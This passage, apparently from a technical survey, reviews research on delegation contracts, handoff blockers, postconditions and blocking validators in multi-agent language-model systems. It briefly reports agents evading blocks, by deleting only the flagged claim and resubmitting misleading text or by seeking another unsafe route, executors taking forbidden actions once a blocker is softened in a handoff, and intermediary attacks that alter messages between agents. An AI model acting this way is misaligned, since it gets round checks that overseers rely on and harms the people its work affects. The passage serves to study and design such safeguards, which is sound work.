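A list of actions is still coarse, because `send_external` would let the sub-agent send any document to anyone. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares the sub-agent's permissions with its parent's in five areas: purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and the number of further delegations allowed. The sub-agent may not exceed its parent in any of them, and the number of further delegations must decrease with each delegation. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may summarise confidential contracts and send the result to the user or to internal destinations. It may create a formatting agent that sends only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an external web address to that agent's destinations, the system rejects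 the delegation before the agent receives any work.

Some actions are harmless separately but not together, such as reading a confidential file and sending a message outside the company. *Bounded Agents* (2026) handles these with a list of forbidden combinations. At each delegation, the sub-agent may use only the resources, actions and data classes that both the parent's contract and the new one permit, and it must obey the forbidden combinations listed in either. No later delegation can remove these prohibitions.

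Permissions can also change after the handoff. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most an agent could do under a delegation from what it may do at a given moment. A valid credential establishes only that upper limit. For an irreversible action, the control layer should therefore check authority when the sub-agent accepts the task and again just before it acts.

The set arithmetic is simple, but writing the sets is difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing at each step as a design intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus. There is still no agreed way to describe a task's scope precisely enough for a machine while keeping it understandable to the user who grants it.

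### Unresolved blockers

Ana and the orchestrator are both allowed to send documents externally, so the authority check passes, but the missing review should still stop this document. A *blocker* is a condition that rules out certain actions until somebody resolves it. The main risk is that it gets lost between the agent that finds it and the agent that acts.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with synthetic office tasks, including the vendor summary on which Ana's case is based. Other tasks involved exporting customer data, changing audit logs and relying on policy exceptions. Each run had a reviewer that saw the full policy, a generator that wrote the handoff, and an executor that chose an action. The executor saw the handoff and the goal but not the policy or the approval record. In all 1,296 runs, across six model configurations, the reviewer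 had correctly found the blocker, so any later loss came from the handoff or from the executor's response to it.

The researchers counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff no longer presented it as an active restriction, for example because it omitted the blocker or mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. When the handoff passed on the blocker unchanged, no blocker was deactivated and no executor chose a forbidden action. The researchers then had the generator rewrite the handoff in five ways, some in several versions. For each way, the table gives the version with the highest deactivation rate.

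| Way of rewriting the handoff | Effect on the blocker | Deactivation | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | Successive summaries drop fields or turn a stop into a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | The handoff leaves the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | Apparent agreement absorbs the objection | 76.4% | 33.3% |
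| Plan assimilation | A plan comes first, and the stop becomes a change to ongoing work | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | An earlier approval stands in for a current one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Multihop compression damaged the most handoffs but led to only about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. One plausible reason is that a handoff worded "confirm approval if needed" sounds like permission for the receiving agent to use its own judgement, whereas a very short summary may contain little encouragement to act. In a separate comparison, light summarising deactivated 25.0% of blockers without causing any forbidden action, so a system can lose blockers for some time before anyone sees a bad result.

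The rates depend heavily on the model. Across all conditions in the main experiment, including the undamaged controls, deactivation ranged from 16.2% to 70.4%. In a smaller set of runs with other configurations, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated 2.9% of blockers. Multihop compression was also simulated, with all the stages in a single model response. The executor's instructions were to trust the handoff and treat caveats as non-blocking, which probably raised the number of forbidden actions. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for a working company, but the comparisons between handoffs are still informative.

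To find out what a handoff needs, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs from the experiment, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. Executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of these runs. The researchers then inserted four fields:

- the stop status, which marks the condition as blocking
- the prerequisite that remains unmet
- the authority that can resolve it
- a fallback that is allowed in the meantime

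With all four fields in place, forbidden actions fell to 0.0%, and the share of executors that recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

The stop status had the largest effect. In a related test with newly generated handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0.0%. Adding only the fallback reduced them to 10.9%, only the authority to 21.9%, and only the prerequisite to 73.4%. An executor that reads "security approval is missing" still has to decide whether that matters.

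A contract should still carry the other three fields. The stop status prevents the sub-agent from sending Ana's document, but the document will never reach the vendor unless someone knows which approval is missing and whom to ask. The contract should also name the blocked action, because without it a validator could not determine that the sub-agent may still read the document and request approval. Sun and colleagues inserted a statement of the blocked action even when they left out the stop status.

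Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs unrepaired and instead told the executor to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, nearly as good as the repair. But 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker. If the executor passes such a handoff to another agent that lacks the instruction, the second agent is in the same position as the original executors. Testers who look only at the final action would miss this, so a validator should check the handoff's blocker fields too.

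In all of these tests, a model decided whether to respect the blocker. With a field like `active: true`, ordinary code can refuse the `send_external` call whatever the model decides, provided the field is present and correct. Sun and colleagues knew the right answer for every task and inserted it, and when they inserted the fallback, they also replaced the recommended action. A live system doesn't have the right answer in advance, so it has to get the blocker from another source.

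### Typed fields with the wrong contents

It would be natural to conclude that handoffs should be in typed JSON, with a named field for every restriction. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found that this alone does not reliably help. They wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent had to pass on useful facts together with rules about their use, such as "for the coordinator only". A language model then judged how well each rule survived, from 0 if the handoff omitted it to 1 if it was intact. Free text and the typed schema scored as follows:

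| Model | Free text | Typed schema | Template with fixed sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.949 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.847 | 0.941 |

The typed schema beat free text on only one of the three models. A template that only separated the facts from the surrounding context did at least as well as free text on all three. Length mattered more than format. When the handoff had to fit into 25 words, the score for rules fell to between 0.557 and 0.690, while the score for facts stayed above 0.97. Relabeling the rules from "context" to "instructions" had little effect.

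This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' repair, but in that experiment the researchers inserted the correct contents themselves. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of formats, a language model filled in the schema, and a model can weaken a rule in a JSON field as easily as in a sentence. A validator that checks only whether the field is present would accept the weakened version.

Another test by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the receiving agent a typed list of the audiences allowed to see each fact, prepared by hand from the correct answers. In 48 runs per model, the two main models leaked nothing and Qwen3-32B leaked four times. When they kept a similar structure but reversed the meaning of the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 runs and the other two models in 38 and 35. With errors in about 5% of the audience labels, the two main models leaked in two and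 three of 48 runs, and with errors in about 30%, they leaked in 11 and 15.

An explicit rule in plain English worked nearly as well as the correct typed list, with GPT-5-mini leaking in two of 48 runs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in one. In a test that varied the strength of the wording, GPT-5-mini leaked in 35 of 48 runs with the vague instruction "use discretion" and in two with a statement that the information was confidential. A system also cannot count on a later agent to restore a missing rule. When the original text contained no rule, only three of 40 generated handoffs added any restriction.

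In a delegation contract, a language model should therefore not rewrite a blocker on its way to the next agent. Code should copy the blocker from the record in which the reviewer or policy system entered it, and the validator should compare the copy with the original before the sub-agent accepts the task. Typed fields help because code can copy and compare them exactly. The step from a policy document to the first typed record remains a weak point. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental losses of this kind from deliberate tampering, which also calls for signatures.

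### When the sub-agent needs something outside its contract

A sub-agent can pass every precondition and then discover that it needs more access. While preparing the request for approval, Ana's sub-agent may find that the security team wants to know whether the vendor has signed a confidentiality agreement. The answer is in the legal archive, which the sub-agent's contract does not cover. Giving it access would be quick, but would let a single agent both read the legal archive and send messages outside the company.

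Liu and colleagues, who work at PwC China and Tsinghua University, propose a rule called *derivation closure*. Each contract is closed, which means that it lists every operation, evidence source, message format, outside effect and budget that the sub-agent may use. If the sub-agent needs anything else, the following happens:

1. The runtime (the software that runs the agents) records the need as an unmet dependency and does not extend the existing contract.
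2. It compiles a new contract that covers the missing tool or data.
3. The new contract goes through the same deterministic checks as any other.
4. If it passes, the runtime starts a new sub-agent under that contract.
5. The new sub-agent returns its conclusions with references to the sources, without passing on the full documents.

In the example, the new sub-agent would be allowed to read only one record in the legal archive and could not send anything externally. It would report that the vendor signed the agreement and give the record's identifier. If no suitable sub-agent is available, or the run has used up its allowance of new contracts, the runtime records what is still missing and stops deriving contracts. Because a new contract is the only way to gain access, the log lists every tool and source the system made available during the run.

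This rule is compatible with the authority rule only if the new sub-agent's parent is the orchestrator. If the parent were the sub-agent that asked for help, the intersection would exclude the legal archive, because that sub-agent has no access to it. Ana's rights still apply. If she may not read the archive, no chain of new contracts should get its contents for her, and the request has to go to someone with more authority. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly lets an agent replace a subgoal during a run, but replacing the original contract requires authorisation from the person or organisation the agent acts for, and starts a new run.

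Confidential information can leak even when each agent stays within its own contract. The archive agent can read a confidential clause and include it in its answer, and the sending agent can then forward it to the vendor. Liu and colleagues therefore also check the whole graph of planned steps for forbidden paths, such as reading a restricted source and then publishing, and repeat the check when the runtime adds a step. This check can identify a risky route but does not detect whether the confidential clause is actually in the message.

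Derivation closure also adds handoffs, so for a single harmless lookup, a designer may do better to include the source in the original contract. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with running agents, so nobody knows how often a new contract prevents more trouble than it causes.

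## Postconditions: checks before a result moves on

A result can pass every check in a contract and still be wrong. Suppose the orchestrator sends the €6,000 quote back to the pricing agent, which now returns this one for the same €10,000 order:

```yaml
# Constructed example
price_eur: 9200
delivery_date: 2026-12-14
all_in_stock: true
```

The quote is *well formed*, as POST-1 requires, because it has the required fields with values of the right type. It is also *permitted* under POST-2, because €9,200 is above the contract's minimum of €9,000. But the quote is not *true*, because the warehouse has run out of one item. Neither postcondition checks stock, so the validator passes the quote to the agent that writes to the customer.

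In *VReAct*, a design for adding verifiers to agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) point out that every deterministic check misses errors its condition doesn't cover.

If an independent record exists, the contract's author can turn a question of truth into a rule:

```yaml
POST-3: result.all_in_stock == stock_system.has_all(order.items)
```

The quote now fails, provided the stock system is right. But there is no record to check a claim like "the customer will accept a later delivery" against, so nobody can write a similar rule for it.

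Whether an action is permitted can also depend on the state of other systems. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a well-formed tool call may refer to an out-of-date identifier or try to update a record that doesn't exist yet. An attempted action also doesn't show that anything changed. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, a tool can reject a well-formed request, for instance because the agent lacks authorisation. The scoring treats this as evidence of an attempt, not of success. If the pricing agent reports that it has saved the quote, a postcondition should therefore check that the quote is in the database.

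The same benchmark treats an undeclared check as absent rather than passed. A validator could do the same, so the orchestrator would see that the price check passed and that there was no stock check, instead of a single "passed" for the whole quote.

### Separate fields for facts and hypotheses

Song's separate fields for facts, hypotheses and known gaps are at least as useful for results as for instructions. A stock agent could return this:

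```yaml
# Constructed example
verified_facts:
  - claim: 40 units of A-17 in stock
    source: stock-system/5521, read 2026-12-05 09:10
hypotheses:
  - claim: B-04 will arrive before 14 December
known_gaps:
  - no confirmed date from the supplier of B-04
```

The orchestrator can promise A-17 to the customer but not B-04. If the stock agent had written "A-17 is in stock and B-04 arrives before 14 December", the two claims would look equally reliable, and the next agent would probably repeat both.

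The separation also helps when sub-agents disagree. Song requires a coordinating agent that receives conflicting or incomplete findings to verify the evidence or report the uncertainty, rather than adopt the more confident account. The user interface likewise must not show a result marked "insufficient evidence" as a green "Confirmed" card.

A language model fills in the fields and can put a guess under verified facts, so the labels alone are not evidence. A validator can require a source for each fact, fetch the record, compare the value, and move anything unsupported to the hypotheses. This works for numbers, dates, names and quotations, but not for a judgment such as "the supplier is unreliable", because a link to the supplier's file shows only that the file exists. Song did not measure how much the rule reduces errors.

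### Checks written by the planner

A person can write postconditions for a task that comes up every day, but an orchestrator often invents sub-tasks while it runs. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, have the orchestrator write the checks as well. Their system, VeriMAP, works as follows:

1. A planner splits the task into sub-tasks and records which ones need the output of others. It gives every input and output a fixed name.
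2. For each sub-task, the planner writes one or more checks. It uses Python for formats, calculations and program behaviour, and plain-language instructions to a model grader for things like summaries.
3. A sub-agent, which doesn't see the overall task, does the work and returns structured data.
4. The verifier runs all the checks, and one failure fails the sub-task.
5. The sub-agent tries again with the error message or the grader's explanation, up to a default limit of three attempts.
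6. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan, up to a default limit of five rounds.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a competition problem that asks whether there is a value of x that does not solve (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2. The sub-agent returned both values, but only 2 is correct. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is impossible, while substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every a.

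A generic model checker, given only the output of the preceding step, accepted both values. VeriMAP's planner had also supplied the context from the first step and written a Python check on the symbolic expression. The result failed this check, and the sub-agent then found the right answer. A validator often needs a task's inputs as well as its output, as POST-2 needs the list price.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single agent and with two simpler multi-agent systems, one without checks and one in which a model judged each result against the sub-task's instruction. All the multi-agent systems used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini for the sub-agents, both now old models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

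| Benchmark | Single GPT-4.1 agent | No checks | Generic model check | VeriMAP | VeriMAP without replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 31.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 89.2 |
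| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 32.0 |

VeriMAP came first on all five, although its lead over the single agent was sometimes tiny. The paper's introduction gives its lead on Olympiads as 9.8 points, but the results show a lead of only 0.4 points there and 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG.

Checks written for the sub-task added about 12 points over the generic check on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads, but only 0.6 on MultiHopRAG. On MultiHopRAG, the planner wrote an average of 7.36 plain-language checks per task and 0.25 in Python, so a model did nearly all the grading. When Xu and colleagues used o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP still beat the generic check on the other four benchmarks but scored 10.0 and 14.4 points lower, respectively, on MultiHopRAG. Specific criteria seem to help mainly where code can test them.

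Replanning accounts for much of the gain on the hard tasks. Without it, VeriMAP scored more than nine points lower on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. Removing replanning did not lower the generic check's score on BigCodeBench-Hard, probably because that check almost never reported a failure there.

In the runs without replanning, a failed result still went to the next sub-agent with no second attempt, according to the paper's appendix. Yet VeriMAP scored 32 points higher on GSM8K than the system without checks, which also lacked structured messages. So some of VeriMAP's advantage probably comes from clearer plans and named inputs rather than from stopping bad results.

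Xu and colleagues also counted the checks' own mistakes:

| Benchmark | Wrong result passed: VeriMAP | Wrong result passed: generic check | Right result failed: VeriMAP | Right result failed: generic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| HumanEval | 2.1% | 13.5% | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% | 71.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
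| Olympiads | 55.4% | 65.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

These figures appear to be shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, the system with the generic check solved 28.4% of the tasks and passed a wrong result on 71.6%. These add up to 100%, so the generic check seems to have accepted every wrong program.

VeriMAP's checks also let many errors through. On Olympiads, about 40% of tasks ended with a right answer that met every postcondition, and 55% ended with a wrong answer that also met them all. The planner writes its checks without knowing the solution, so a check on a hard problem can be as wrong as the answer.

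On programming tasks, VeriMAP had the opposite problem of failing correct programs. One likely reason is that a sub-task fails if any one of its checks fails. The planner wrote about 14 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard. If each check had an independent 1% chance of failing a correct program, about 13% of correct programs would fail (1 − 0.99¹⁴).

Xu and colleagues suggest that future work could weight the checks. With Ye and Tan's weighted criteria, however, a result could pass even though it broke an important limit. It is probably safer to keep the strict rule and remove checks that don't protect anything the next agent needs.

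### Code or a model as the checker

A model grader can attempt checks that code cannot, such as whether a letter answers the customer's complaint. When both can check the same condition, code has usually done better. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, a deterministic verifier caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a model checker caught 59.0%.

Model graders can also be expensive. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, studied attacks in which an intermediary alters messages between agents. They had a model judge the messages, and in one set-up (the MetaGPT framework with Gemini 2.5 Pro) this raised token use to 35 times the baseline. In separate tests on other frameworks, the judge also blocked harmless outputs, with rates that varied widely:

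| Benchmark | Harmless outputs blocked in AutoGen | Harmless outputs blocked in CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0% | 40.9% |

If a check of this kind can stop the work, each of these blocks is a *false halt*, a stop on a correct handoff. The rate ranged from 0% to 44.2%, so a designer can't rely on a false-halt rate measured on someone else's system. The worst cost and the worst blocking rate come from different experiments, so no single judge in the paper showed both.

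Lun and colleagues' own method added no tokens, but unlike the judge, it doesn't interpret the message. It sends the message over five routes and compares digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. If more than half of the digests agree, the receiver accepts the message. This detects tampering as long as most routes are uncompromised. The false statement about stock would still pass, because all five copies would match. The experiment is therefore evidence of how many tokens a model judge can add, but it doesn't show that a deterministic check can replace one.

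Other cost figures vary just as much. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several model-based verifiers, including debates between models and majority votes over repeated answers. Checking a single output with one verifier raised cost by up to 53.2 times and latency by up to 28.9 times, and the more expensive verifiers were not always more accurate. In VeriMAP, checking added about a tenth of a US cent per task, partly because Python did much of the checking on programming tasks.

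A sensible order is to run the deterministic checks first and have a model check only the results that pass. Afoud and Wu designed their verifiers this way and tested part of the design on questions that require four linked lookups. The best verified set-up answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two, while the two set-ups without verification answered none. Deterministic checks made eight of the nine corrections without using a model. But this was a pilot of 47 runs with a small, 8-billion-parameter model, and Afoud and Wu could not separate the effect of the checks from that of other controls, such as limits on repeated actions.

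In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the model judge cannot override a failed programmatic check, and code verifies that the evidence the judge cites exists. In the pricing example, a grader that objects to a promise in the covering letter would have to quote the sentence, and code would search the letter for it. This would catch an objection to a sentence the letter doesn't contain, but it wouldn't show whether the grader had interpreted a real sentence correctly.

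### Where to put the checks

A system can check every handoff or only the final output. Singh and Pawar (2026) compared these options in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using four agents that worked in sequence on questions about company accounts. A researcher extracted figures from financial filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, and a writer turned them into a report. A reviewer then checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

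Singh and Pawar introduced 346 errors across 140 questions, all directly after the researcher's step. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

They expected errors to become harder to find as later agents transformed them. In their example, the analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from a false cost of $71.2 billion, and the writer then attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption. A first experiment, in which all four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, supports this. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared numbers with reference values flagged 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report.

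A second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared three arrangements. The checks at the handoffs and at the end used the same deterministic number matcher.

| Measure | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of the introduced errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
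| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their experiment doesn't isolate timing. No agent came after the end check to correct the errors it found, so it could not reduce the number that survived. The handoff checks came earlier and also gave the next agent the correct value. A fair comparison would let the end check return the report to the analyst with the correct value. Such a check could probably have removed many errors, since the matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in the final report.

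For the same reason, the small differences between the first two columns are probably due to chance. The quality score, for example, was 0.28 points higher with an end check than with no check, even though the end check changed nothing. With checks at every handoff, the score was 0.23 points lower than with no check, a smaller difference, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the checks caused. Some loss of quality is plausible, because in 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not insert the right one.

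The matcher also compared each figure with reference values from the benchmark, which many live systems don't have. A company that holds its accounts as structured data could do the same, but often the sub-agent's task is to find the number. The low rate of false alarms, one in 266 interventions, also depends on those reference values. The experiment did not test errors below 5%, which are harder to distinguish from rounding.

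More checks of the same kind added very little. The three handoff checks detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors respectively. If their misses had been independent, the share that all three missed would have been

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106,

and together they would have caught 89.4%. They caught 76.9%. The check after the researcher accounts for 75.4 points of this, so the two later checks added only 1.5 points between them. Nearly everything the later checks found was an error that the researcher's check had already flagged. What it missed, they mostly missed as well, in part because all three could fail on the same change of format, such as "71200" for "$71.2B". A second check is more useful if it relies on a different source or method.

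The researcher's check dominates partly because the design introduced every error just before it. In practice, the analyst can also make mistakes, which a check on the researcher's output can't catch. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise distinguishes errors that an agent inherits, which a check intercepts, from new errors that the agent generates, which the check does not repair. Even perfect checks on the inputs therefore leave some errors in the output.

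Ro and colleagues reached a different ranking by introducing faults at every position. They generated more than 100 workflows and over 15,000 traces, and measured how much a fault at each step damaged the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later agents often corrected faults in the steps between. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. *Sherlock* therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the intermediate steps with the most inputs, as far as the budget allows. With the same budget, this gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

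The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the end check in *Sherlock* can revise the output and Singh and Pawar's could not. *Sherlock* also used small, older models, with Llama 3.1 8B for the main work, and a ranking of steps may change with models that make different mistakes.

A check on the final outcome can also miss problems along the way. Rezaeian and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an unchecked plan for 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. The agent reached the right final result in 94% of the tasks, but every tool call was valid when the agent made it in only 47%. After the researchers added a model that checked the plan before execution, the share of fully valid runs rose to 94%. An invalid call followed by a successful repair may be harmless in a test environment, but in a live system the calls before the repair may already have charged a customer.

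For the pricing example, this evidence supports checking the quote before any agent uses its numbers and checking the complete offer before anyone sends it. The second check needs a way to return the offer for correction. Another check in between is worthwhile if an agent combines several results at that point, or if the next action is hard to undo.

### Corrections that arrive late

Checks take time, but other agents can continue working while a check runs. *Sherlock* starts the next steps immediately and discards their work if the check changes the result they relied on. On one programming benchmark, this reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 48.7%. *Sherlock* decides whether a revision matters by measuring how much its wording overlaps with the original. This measure was no better than chance for code and mathematics, so for those tasks the system redoes the later steps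 whenever the check revises a result. The method suits only steps that a system can undo, which rules out actions such as emailing a customer.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examines a different risk, which arises when agents keep revising an estimate and each correction refers to an old version of it. In the simplest form of the model, the error e changes from one round to the next according to

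eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − β · eₜ₋δ,

where β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. Suppose a price estimate is €100 too high and each correction removes 80% of the error it refers to. Without delay, the error falls to €20 and then €4. With a delay of two rounds, the first three corrections all still refer to the original €100. The error goes from 100 to 20, −60 and −140, and by the eighth round it is about +215. Each correction would have been reasonable two rounds earlier, but together they make the estimate worse.

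In this simple case, the error shrinks to zero only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), so a longer delay requires a weaker correction. The limit is 2 without delay, 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two and about 0.28 for five. Itkin's full model also lets agents move towards one another's estimates, which changes the limits.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the mathematics. Itkin ran debates on eight numerical questions in which a program calculated a correction from the known answer and told the agents to follow it. In an exploratory analysis, delaying the correction by five rounds made the errors vary significantly more in five of six models. This shows that models can pass on a delayed correction from outside, but the program imposed the rule that causes the swings.

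A second study, closer to normal checking, used 400 factual questions and a model as the verifier. Itkin could not determine whether delay made errors vary more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

A sub-agent could receive a correction to a result it has already replaced, for example if a pricing agent keeps revising a quote while the validator is still checking an earlier one. This doesn't happen in an ordinary handoff, where the sub-agent waits for the verdict. If each result has a version number and the verdict includes it, the pricing agent can ignore the outdated correction.

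## Whether a failed check should stop the work

The pricing agent's second quote, €9,200 with delivery on 14 December, fails POST-3 because one item is out of stock. The validator could respond in four ways:

- *Log it.* The validator records the failure, and the quote goes unchanged to the agent that writes to the customer.
- *Annotate and pass on.* The quote goes on with a note attached, such as "stock not confirmed".
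- *Correct and pass on.* The validator replaces the wrong value, here by setting `all_in_stock` to false.
- *Stop.* The quote reaches no other agent, and the orchestrator receives the failed check with its evidence.

A *blocking check* stops the handoff if it fails. If an *advisory check* fails, the work continues and the validator only logs, annotates or corrects the failure.

A note helps only if the next agent acts on it, and Sun and colleagues' executors often ignored a blocker that was passed to them as a caveat. Correcting a value requires a source for the right one, which Singh and Pawar's handoff checks had. A correction can also leave the rest of the result inconsistent. The pricing agent probably chose 14 December assuming everything was in stock, so if `all_in_stock` is corrected to false but the date stays the same, the quote is still wrong.

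### The argument for blocking

People who favour stopping work when a check fails usually argue that errors spread from agent to agent, that they take more work to fix later, and that warnings go unread. Each of these claims is true of only some workflows.

An agent that receives a wrong value normally has no reason to doubt it. In one of Elina's simulated workflows, an insurance agent set a payout at €1,310 where the policy allowed €810, and the next agent's job was to make payments. Elina also calculates that if each of n handoffs succeeds independently with probability p, the whole workflow succeeds with probability pⁿ, which is only 82% for ten handoffs at 98% each.

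Elina points out that real agents aren't independent. They sometimes repair errors as well as repeat them, as they did in *Sherlock*. Several defects that Elina planted never reached a handoff because the model corrected them first. Blocking made almost no difference in a software-development workflow where agents kept returning to the original specification. Errors are most likely to spread where the receiving agent has only the handoff to work from.

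Late repairs are expensive if somebody has to repeat the later agents' work, or if an action can't be undone. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark on which blocking forbidden tool calls raised the share of tasks that agents completed. Those calls would otherwise have silently changed records and made the task unrecoverable. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar gates on another benchmark, tau2-bench, and found no significant effect. A repair that only requires running three cheap agents again may cost a few cents, much less than the cost of a person's time spent on a false halt.

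There is fairly good evidence that warnings alone do little. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the system only logged a monitor's flags and in 10.8% when it was set to abort flagged runs. In Elina's study, an e-commerce agent repeatedly counted the same revenue twice. The validator detected this, but the rule was advisory, so the wrong total went on to the next agent.

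Blocks can fail in much the same way, though. In *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, Besanson (2026) notes that people who receive too many escalations become less reliable reviewers. Someone who has stopped reading warnings may also start approving halted work without looking at it. Agents can also get around a block. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports that a serious error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block. In some of them, the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that look for another unsafe route when a rule blocks the direct one.

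### Side effects have to wait for the check

A blocking check can prevent only effects that haven't happened yet. If a pricing agent has already emailed a quote, stopping the handoff doesn't retract it.

Song's rule for this is that "every mutation has one named owner", where a mutation is any action that changes something outside the agent. Sub-agents return proposals, and the handoff names the owner who may carry them out. For the quote, the handoff could look like this:

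```yaml
# Constructed example
proposal:
  action: send_quote
  price_eur: 9200
decision_owner: orchestrator
commit_only_after: [POST-1, POST-2, POST-3]
```

The pricing agent should have no permission to send email, because otherwise the rule would work only if the agent followed it. Once the checks have passed, the orchestrator sends the control layer a request to send the quote. In Song's design, the control layer returns one of three decisions (authorised, needs approval or denied) and records both the proposal and the decision. Song also recommends an automated test that the system halts before any side effect and follows the contract whether a simulated reviewer then approves or rejects the action.

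Naming a single owner also helps because, if two agents are both allowed to send the quote, the customer could get two versions, and each agent could assume that the other has waited for the checks.

The owner has to allow for data that may have changed since the sub-agent read it. A simple guard blocks the commit whenever any of the data is out of date, even if the action is still harmless. If an order needs 5 units and the stock has gone from 40 to 39, the quote is still good. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests commit guards on paired scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't. A better guard would rerun the postcondition on the new data instead of comparing timestamps.

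Some side effects don't need this treatment. For example, a sub-agent can write notes to its own temporary folder immediately, because deleting them later does no harm.

### The Maat study

A blocking check is useful only if it is right often enough. The most direct evidence comes from Elina's study of Maat, the commercial validator. The study's result depends heavily on how one scores the runs that Maat stopped.

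The study used six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is now an old model. Each workflow ran in three modes. In *off* mode, nothing checked the handoffs. In *warn* mode, Maat recorded its findings and the work continued. In *intervene* mode, a blocking finding ended or redirected the run. There were 522 trials, 174 in each mode.

Elina planted defects by corrupting data that an agent would treat as authoritative, because capable models often resist plain instructions to be careless. A program then scored each run from 0 to 7 on seven fixed checks, without using a language model. A run that Maat stopped because of a confirmed defect received full marks, even though it delivered no finished work.

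Maat stopped 94 of the 174 intervene runs, and Elina read every one of those halts:

- 45 stopped the planted defect.
- 13 stopped another real defect, such as a deal total that didn't match its line items.
- 1 was a legitimate escalation, in which the agent could not determine a payout.
- 35, or 37%, were false halts on correct output.

The validator, not the model, caused the false halts. In 22 of them, a setting left over from earlier trials had switched Maat to its strictest level, where every value needs a source. The agents had supplied sources, but Maat checked only one place for them. In another 8, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as missing data. In 4 cases, it compared a correct denial of an insurance claim, which pays €0, with the amount due on a valid claim. In the last case, it treated the number of transactions per country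 as a tax rate.

One fault caused most of the false halts. Without those 22, 13 of 72 halts would have been false, or 18%. But faults like this are hard to predict, and a deterministic check gives the same wrong result whenever the same situation recurs.

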